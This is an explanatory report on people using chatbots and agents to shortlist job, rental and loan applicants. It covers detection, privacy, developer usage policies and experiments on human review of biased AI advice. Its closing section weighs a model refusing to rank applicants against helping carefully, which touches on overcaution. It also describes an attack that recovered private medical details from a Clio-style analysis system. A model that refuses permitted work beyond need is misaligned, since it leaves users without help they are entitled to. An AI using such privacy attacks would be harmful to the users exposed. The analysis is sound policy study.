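Job applicants and recruiters can send a chatbot nearly identical messages. The applicant behind CV 9 and the manager might each paste it in with the dispatch advert and ask, "How strong is this application?" A user who submits CVs from twelve different people is probably a recruiter, but a landlord who asks about one tenant at a time gives no such clue. Someone doing Microsoft's training exercise also compares several CVs, though no real job depends on the result.

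A manager with twelve CVs could open a new chat for each one and ask for a score. She would be making one decision, but no single conversation would contain a comparison. A developer could look for accounts that submit many different people's CVs, but it would have to link each user's chats, which makes studying usage more intrusive.

Studies that count conversations can miss most of the decisions a personal agent makes. A manager may ask an agent once to sort job applications, and the agent may then make hundreds of decisions over several months. A study would record one use, or none if its sample missed the month of the request. Counting the applications the agent labels or moves would be more informative, if the developer keeps those records.

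People usually make the decision outside the chat. Chin and Richmond couldn't observe whether anyone used ChatGPT's output, or whether a specialist reviewed it first. In the Stanford study, people usually adapted Claude's output rather than using it unchanged, but that average may not hold for shortlists.

Business accounts are a large gap in the published research. Tamkin and colleagues left out Claude's Team, Enterprise and API customers in 2024, and Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers also excluded them in 2026. Chin and Richmond studied individual ChatGPT accounts and warn against applying their results to Enterprise users. A study could therefore include the warehouse manager's own account but would not cover a loan officer's use of the bank's assistant.

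A developer may leave some conversations out of a study, but it may not have others at all. Anthropic also ran Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but not on traffic from trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which it doesn't store their conversations. For other accounts, how long a developer keeps a chat can depend on the product, the contract and the user's settings. A developer that decides in December to study hiring chats from the spring may already have deleted many of them.

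Developers receive no usage data from models that people download and run themselves. Anyone can run Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gap in the mortgage audit, on their own computer, and Meta receives neither the application nor the answer. If developers monitored hosted chatbots more closely, some users might switch to downloaded models. Developers would then count fewer decisions, even though applicants were treated no better.

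### What employers and applicants can find out

An employer has different evidence from the developer. It knows who got the interviews, and it can ask the manager how she chose them. How much it can learn from its computers depends mainly on how she reached the model:

| Access | What the developer may have | What the employer may have |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's own account on a work computer | The chat | A record that she visited the site |
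| Manager's own account on her phone | The chat | Nothing |
| Assistant the employer licensed | The chat, if the contract lets the developer keep it | Records of use, and perhaps the text |
| Agent connected to work email | The instruction and some record of its actions | Perhaps a record that an outside app has access |
| Downloaded model on a work computer | Nothing | Perhaps the software and its files |

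A network log is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, as the department in Victoria's child protection case found. A manager's visit to a chatbot just before she sends out interview invitations might be suspicious, but she could equally have been asking for help with the wording.

An employer has the best chance of detecting these uses when its staff use an assistant it has licensed. If a bank keeps its staff's prompts, it can search them for words like "applicant" and "safest", and compare their dates with those of its lending decisions. It can also see who sent each request, so it won't confuse applicants with recruiters. But the bank bought the assistant for writing letters, so someone there has to think of checking whether staff also use it for lending decisions.

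An employer could install software that records what staff type on work computers. This would catch more chats but also more private messages, and a sixty-person firm is unlikely to have anyone to review the recordings. Asking every hiring manager to note how they made each shortlist would be cheaper. A manager who had never thought to declare the chat might well mention it in the note, though one who was hiding it could lie.

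Rejected applicants can learn the least. In the EU and the UK, data protection law lets them ask an employer for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The firm might send the CV, some emails and any interview notes, and believe that was everything. An applicant could also ask the developer, but would have to guess which chatbot the manager had used. Even if the guess was right, the developer might struggle to find the CV, because it would be in the manager's account and the applicant may not know the manager's name.

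Applicants could also try a paired test on the employer. Different treatment would suggest discrimination whether a person or a chatbot had made the decision, but it couldn't identify the chatbot. With a single vacancy, the difference could also be due to chance.

### The privacy objection

Closer monitoring would affect many people who have done nothing wrong. To find 95 decisions about applicants, the classifier in the example has to process all 100,000 conversations, including those about illness, debt and divorce. If reviewers read the flagged chats, they would also see CVs from people who never agreed to share them with a chatbot company, including CV 9, which mentions the applicant's fourteen months caring for a parent.

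Anthropic says in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations. That applies to research on general patterns, but in safety investigations, according to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The privacy of a Clio study therefore depends partly on Anthropic's rules about when staff may use each version.

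Even the research version may not be completely private. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio running on their own computers. They targeted invented medical chats, assuming the attacker already knew the person's age, sex and one symptom. They recovered the person's disease for up to 65% of the chats, and nearly every disease they identified was correct. The share fell when the copy processed more conversations.

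Anthropic had a team at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published results, and the team identified none. The company thinks an outsider could plant conversations that expose someone else's, but that this would be far too difficult to be worth the effort, partly because it announces a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn those details in advance, and that the audit didn't cover such an attack. Their experiment shows that Clio's protections can fail under favourable conditions, but not that the published results have exposed any real person.

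The usual reply to the privacy objection is that a developer can learn what to test without identifying anyone. This reply is stronger for counts than for written summaries. Tamkin and colleagues say formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to Clio because it produces detailed text. With the multiple-choice question about applications, the developer could publish only the number of chats under each answer. If users asked the model to choose among applicants in 250 of 250,000 chats, the developer could add a little random noise and report 247 or 254. Readers could then learn almost nothing about whether a particular chat was included, while the developer would still know that about one chat in 1,000 contained such a request.

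Counts can't show how managers phrase their requests or what they do with the answers, but the developer could ask volunteers. In its June study, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to data on how they used Claude. A similar survey could ask managers, landlords and loan officers whether they followed the model's advice and whether their organisation knew they were using it. People with something to hide might not take part, so the answers would probably understate undeclared use, but the developer would get realistic requests for its tests without searching everyone's chats.

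## Whether developers can limit these uses

A developer can try to limit these uses without knowing which users are judging applicants, because its usage policy and the way its model replies apply to everyone. But these users make their decisions outside the chat, and most of the available limits depend on what they do there.

### Usage policies

A developer's usage policy sets out what people may do with its model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) cover the best-known chatbots. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers a model that people can download and run themselves.

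None of the four flatly bans using a model to choose among applicants. Three set conditions, while Meta forbids a harmful result:

| Policy | Rule on jobs, homes and credit | Must the user tell applicants about the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 20 November 2026 | No automating of high-stakes actions without human review | No |
| Anthropic, from 12 November 2026 | A qualified person must meaningfully review a recommendation before anyone acts on it | Yes |
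| Google, last changed in December 2024 | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights without human supervision | No |
| Meta, for Llama 4 | No discrimination or other unlawful or harmful conduct | Not under this rule |

Anthropic's policy, the most specific, covers screening, ranking and rejecting job candidates, ranking rental applications, and assessing loan applicants' creditworthiness. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field and the authority to change the recommendation. The manager may well be qualified to judge dispatch coordinators, but she read only four of the twelve CVs. She also broke the disclosure rule, because her standard rejection email didn't mention AI. OpenAI's policy doesn't define human review, so under it she could argue that glancing at the four was enough.

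Disclosure would give the eight rejected applicants their first hint that a chatbot was involved. But Anthropic doesn't require users to name the company or the model, so an applicant who complained to New York City might still be unable to name the tool.

Anthropic exempts internal summarising and analysis that isn't the final recommendation. The sixty-word CV summaries would probably be exempt, even though the wording of one could keep the applicant with CV 9 from getting an interview.

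Some requests may break a different rule even if a person reviews the answer. Anthropic bans scoring people on their trustworthiness without notifying them or getting their consent, and OpenAI bans evaluating people based on their social behaviour or personal traits. A landlord who asks for a trustworthiness score for each of his twelve enquirers could break both.

#### From bans to conditions

Developers' earlier rules were simpler. An early Anthropic policy prohibited automated decisions about people's employability or eligibility for housing. An older version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibited automated decisions in employment, finance and housing, with no exception for supervised decisions.

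In 2025 Anthropic said its high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, which probably excluded a shortlist a manager made for her own use. The November 2026 policy covers anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but this change seems to bring the manager under the requirements.

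OpenAI's change matters more for agents. Its *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review, while the new version refers to "actions", which include submissions and other steps that materially affect someone. An agent could keep someone from getting a job by moving their application out of the manager's inbox, even if it never formally decides anything.

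#### Enforcement

*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can now act if it suspects a violation, whereas it previously reserved the right to act if it learned of one. The company has also added warnings to its penalties. OpenAI may withdraw access, and lets users appeal. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations.

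The policies contain no figures on how often the companies have penalised anyone over a hiring, tenancy or credit decision. Such figures would be hard to interpret without an estimate of how many cases the companies had missed.

The larger problem is that the conditions concern events outside the chat. A request for the best four of twelve CVs looks the same whether or not the manager then reads the other eight and tells the applicants about the chatbot. Meta's rule is even harder to enforce, because Meta receives no data from a downloaded model. A landlord running Llama on his own computer may not know whether he is breaking the rule either, since he has never tested how the model treats different groups.

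A developer's usage policy can influence what its model does. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many developers say they use human feedback in training to make models less likely to produce output that violates their policies. This works best for outright bans, such as a ban on instructions for a weapon. When a manager asks for a shortlist of job applicants, the model can't tell from the request whether she will meet the policy's conditions for that use.

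### Whether human review corrects the model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do this when the model's recommendations favour one racial group.

Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. These four were about equally qualified, and all had men's names. The fifth had experience in the wrong occupation, as a check that participants were paying attention.

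Each participant chose once without advice and three times with recommendations from a simulated AI. Wilson and colleagues controlled how biased it was. Its moderate bias matched what they had measured in real language models. With severe bias, it recommended both white candidates and neither of the others, or the reverse. After exclusions, they had 1,526 sets of choices from 528 people. These are the results for the eight better-paid jobs:

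| AI's advice | Chance that a participant chose more white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% |
| Severely favours the other group | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. Even participants who called the advice poor were swayed by it. When the AI severely disfavoured white candidates for the better-paid jobs, participants' chance of choosing mostly white candidates fell by about 45 percentage points.

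Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates. They seemed to pick candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

According to the University of Washington (2025), the researchers used AI-written CVs because real hiring data is almost impossible to get. Their experiment made it easy to follow the AI. The four main candidates were equally good, so accepting its advice didn't mean passing over a better person, and the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate. The bias was also hard to spot, because someone who picked two of the four at random would get both white candidates one time in six. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that AI advice decides close calls, but weaker evidence about whether a manager would accept an obviously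 bad shortlist.

#### Professionals

Experience doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and played a game about repaying money. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

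About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Human oversight didn't prevent discrimination in a study that Gaudeul and colleagues summarized for a conference. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, and did so in 55% of cases. If following the AI means choosing the applicant it graded higher, random choices would match it about 50% of the time, so the professionals were far from approving everything it recommended.

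The fair AI reduced bias by sex but not by nationality. People could override it to suit their own preferences, and 60% had said before the task that they preferred German applicants. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

#### A case where review helped

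Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of 58,765 real vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI suggested candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could check its suggestions first or go straight to searching the database themselves.

The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who checked the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more people. Recruiters chose when to use the AI, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so differences between vacancies may explain some of the result.

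Jobindex's recruiters also worked differently from the manager. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and sex from them. For each vacancy, they viewed an average of 106 CVs and contacted 23 people. They could use the AI's list as a starting point and add to it, whereas the manager considered only the people on the chatbot's list.

#### What a reviewer needs

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, considers human review weak evidence of safety unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that they need practice on cases where the AI is known to be wrong and must be able to override it without risking their careers. The manager has the authority to correct the chatbot, but she used it to save time and has read only a third of the CVs.

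Whether her review can correct a mistake depends on the kind of mistake:

| Mistake | If she reads only the four | If she reads all twelve and makes her own list first |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the list lacks a licence the job requires | She can catch it | She can catch it |
| The chatbot leaves out CV 9 despite the dispatch experience | She can't catch it | She will probably catch it |
| The chatbot slightly favours men over thousands of vacancies | She can't catch it | She can't detect it, but her own list doesn't depend on it |

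Making her own list first also keeps the chatbot's answer from influencing her. The twelve CVs are 800 words each, so reading them all at 240 words a minute would take about 40 minutes. That is reasonable for one vacancy, but it uses up most of the time she hoped to save. Reading two of the eight rejected CVs, chosen at random, would be quicker and would give CV 9 a one-in-four chance of a second look.

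Overriding a recommendation more often doesn't necessarily improve hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service companies in which managers who seemed to make more exceptions to a hiring test's results made worse hires on average. A reviewer needs a way to tell good advice from bad. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the experiment with HR and banking staff, recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but a manager who fills a few posts a year has too little data for that.

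### What the model could reply

A developer can't make the manager read twelve CVs, but it could change how the model responds when she asks for the best four. The audits described earlier depended on models answering, though they weren't designed to study refusals. Webster got CV scores from free chatbots in 2025, and the newer models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested ranked invented applicants when asked, so models evidently help with at least some of these requests. The audits don't show how often a chatbot would add a warning or ask a question when a manager makes a casual request.

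These are five possible replies to her request:

| Reply | What the manager receives |
|---|---|
| Refuse | A sentence explaining that the chatbot doesn't choose among applicants |
| Warn | Four names, and a note that the list may be biased and she should read all twelve CVs |
| Ask for job-related criteria | Questions, such as whether the person must have run a dispatch desk or needs a forklift licence |
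| Ignore names | Four CV numbers, chosen without names, pronouns or photos |
| Decline to rank | A table of all twelve in the order she pasted them, with the same facts about each |

**Refusing** keeps the model's judgement out of that conversation, but she could easily get round it by asking which CVs "match the advert most closely" or by pasting them in one at a time. If the model relied on the classifier in the earlier example, it would also refuse many ordinary users by mistake, including applicants working on their own CVs.

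**Warning** the manager wouldn't burden her, but it probably wouldn't change much. In the European experiment, professionals who knew that their AI might lead them to discriminate followed its advice as often as others followed the fair AI's. A more specific note might work better, though the experiment didn't test one. For example, "The applicant in CV 9 isn't on the list but has run a dispatch desk for two years" would give the manager a reason to open that CV.

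**Asking for criteria** lets the manager check the model's choice of "the best four". If she says that running a dispatch desk is essential and a forklift licence is not, she can see whether the list follows her answer. The conversation also leaves a record of what she wanted. But a bad criterion can do consistent harm. If she asks for two years of unbroken employment, the model will follow her instruction and exclude CV 9, along with anyone else who has recently taken time off to care for someone. The model could ask why unbroken employment matters for this job, though a manager in a hurry might just repeat the requirement.

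Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias were unreliable and that a university's name could bring back a racial gap even in anonymous CVs. Changing the model's internal processing worked better. Even if a model ignored every clue to an applicant's background, the person using its list could still see the names. In the European experiment, the professionals could see each applicant's sex and nationality even when the fair AI ignored both.

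If the model declines to rank the applicants, the manager makes the choice herself and still sees all twelve. In a table of the applicants, the row for CV 9 might read: "Acting head of a dispatch desk for two years; now part-time; full-time availability not stated." That wording gives her a question to ask the applicant instead of a reason to reject them. The choice of columns still matters, because a column for career breaks would draw attention to the fourteen-month break. The manager might also reply, "So which four?", and the developer would have to decide whether the model should pick them.

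A developer could combine these replies by having the model ask for criteria, fill in the table, and point out any CV the manager hasn't mentioned that meets the essential criteria. The model would still need a decision audit, because it could describe two equally good applicants differently even without choosing between them.

### Controls in the product

Developers can limit workplace accounts in ways that would be clumsy if applied to every user. A developer could let employers choose whether to block requests to score, rank or reject people, allow them for certain staff, or require extra steps. The bank that licensed an assistant for letters could leave such requests blocked. If the loan officer then asked for the five safest of twelve applicants, the assistant would direct her to the bank's lending process.

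The same classifier's flags would also be correct more often among a bank's lending staff. In the earlier example, one conversation in 1,000 was a decision about an applicant, and about 9% of the flags were correct. If one in 20 of the lending staff's conversations is such a decision, the classifier would flag 4,750 real decisions and 950 other conversations in every 100,000, so about 83% of its flags would be correct. Few of the people it blocked by mistake would be applying for a job or a loan themselves.

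A workplace account could also keep a record of each decision: the request, the model version, everyone the model considered, its answer and the person's final choice. An employer could use these records to check selection rates after a year or explain a rejection, but would also have to store the applicants' personal details securely and eventually delete them. None of this would help if the manager used her own account or her phone, or if the landlord had no employer to choose the settings.

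Agents need a control that applies when they act. OpenAI tells people who use ChatGPT's agent not to make automated decisions about credit, employment or housing without human involvement. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents follow its policy. A developer could build the requirement for human involvement into the product. The agent could draft rejection emails but not send them until someone had opened each CV. A manager could still rush through the CVs, but she would know whom she was rejecting. The agent could also ask her to confirm its instructions whenever a new vacancy appeared, so that it didn't judge drivers by what "promising" had meant for dispatch coordinators.

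Developers could also give the manager a better tool. Staff often keep using unapproved chatbots when the approved ones lack features they want, so a hiring feature would have to be nearly as quick as pasting in twelve CVs. It could be built into the chatbot she already uses, prompt her for her criteria, show all twelve applicants and save a record for her employer. She would then have less reason to hide her use of the chatbot.

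Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, developers that promote a hiring feature would take on the testing duties for a high-risk system, which gives them a reason not to build one.

### Should the model refuse or help carefully?

The argument for refusing is that a model shouldn't judge applicants when nobody has tested it for that task. The experiments suggest that a person who reviews the model's advice may adopt its bias. Careful help could also normalize the practice. A manager who would have read twelve CVs herself may start relying on a chatbot because it produces sensible questions and a neat table.

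Refusals block useful help as well as harmful help. A manager who reads English slowly may need the table to compare people properly. The chief executive who interviewed and hired an applicant only after ChatGPT shortlisted her would have missed a good employee if it had refused. People whose chatbot refuses can also go elsewhere, perhaps to a downloaded model that does the task and keeps no records for anyone to check.

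Whether a chatbot does less harm by refusing or by helping carefully depends heavily on what people do after a refusal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over 100 vacancies 20 good applicants wrongly miss an interview when managers use a careless chatbot, 10 when they use a careful one, and 5 when they work alone. If a third of the managers who get a refusal switch to the careless chatbot and the rest read the CVs themselves, refusing and helping carefully do equal harm. Refusing is better if fewer switch, and worse if more do.

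The number of good applicants that managers wrongly reject when working alone matters just as much. If that number is also 10, refusing to help can never do better than helping carefully. The evidence on how fairly people choose without advice is mixed. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants without advice chose evenly between racial groups for the better-paid jobs, but the field experiment on large US companies found that employers favoured applicants with typically White names.

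The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much normalisation would matter. Moving 100 vacancies from the careless chatbot to the careful one saves 10 good applicants from rejection. Using a chatbot for 100 vacancies that managers would otherwise have handled alone adds 5 wrongful rejections. The number of vacancies handled with a chatbot would therefore have to triple before the benefit disappeared, which could happen if developers put a hiring feature in products with hundreds of millions of users.

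Anthropic and Google have moved from bans towards conditions, which suggests that they prefer careful help to banning these uses, at least in their written policies. OpenAI says it updates its rules partly to keep them from being overly restrictive. But a condition in a policy doesn't make the model's help careful. If the model simply returns four names, the manager gets the same list as before, and she has probably never read the policy that gives her a duty.

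The model can also treat requests differently. The case for refusing is much stronger when someone tells an agent to reject applicants without showing their applications to anyone, because no reviewer will see the result and all three companies' policies already prohibit it. The agent could decline to send the rejections and offer to put all twelve applications in a folder for the manager to read.
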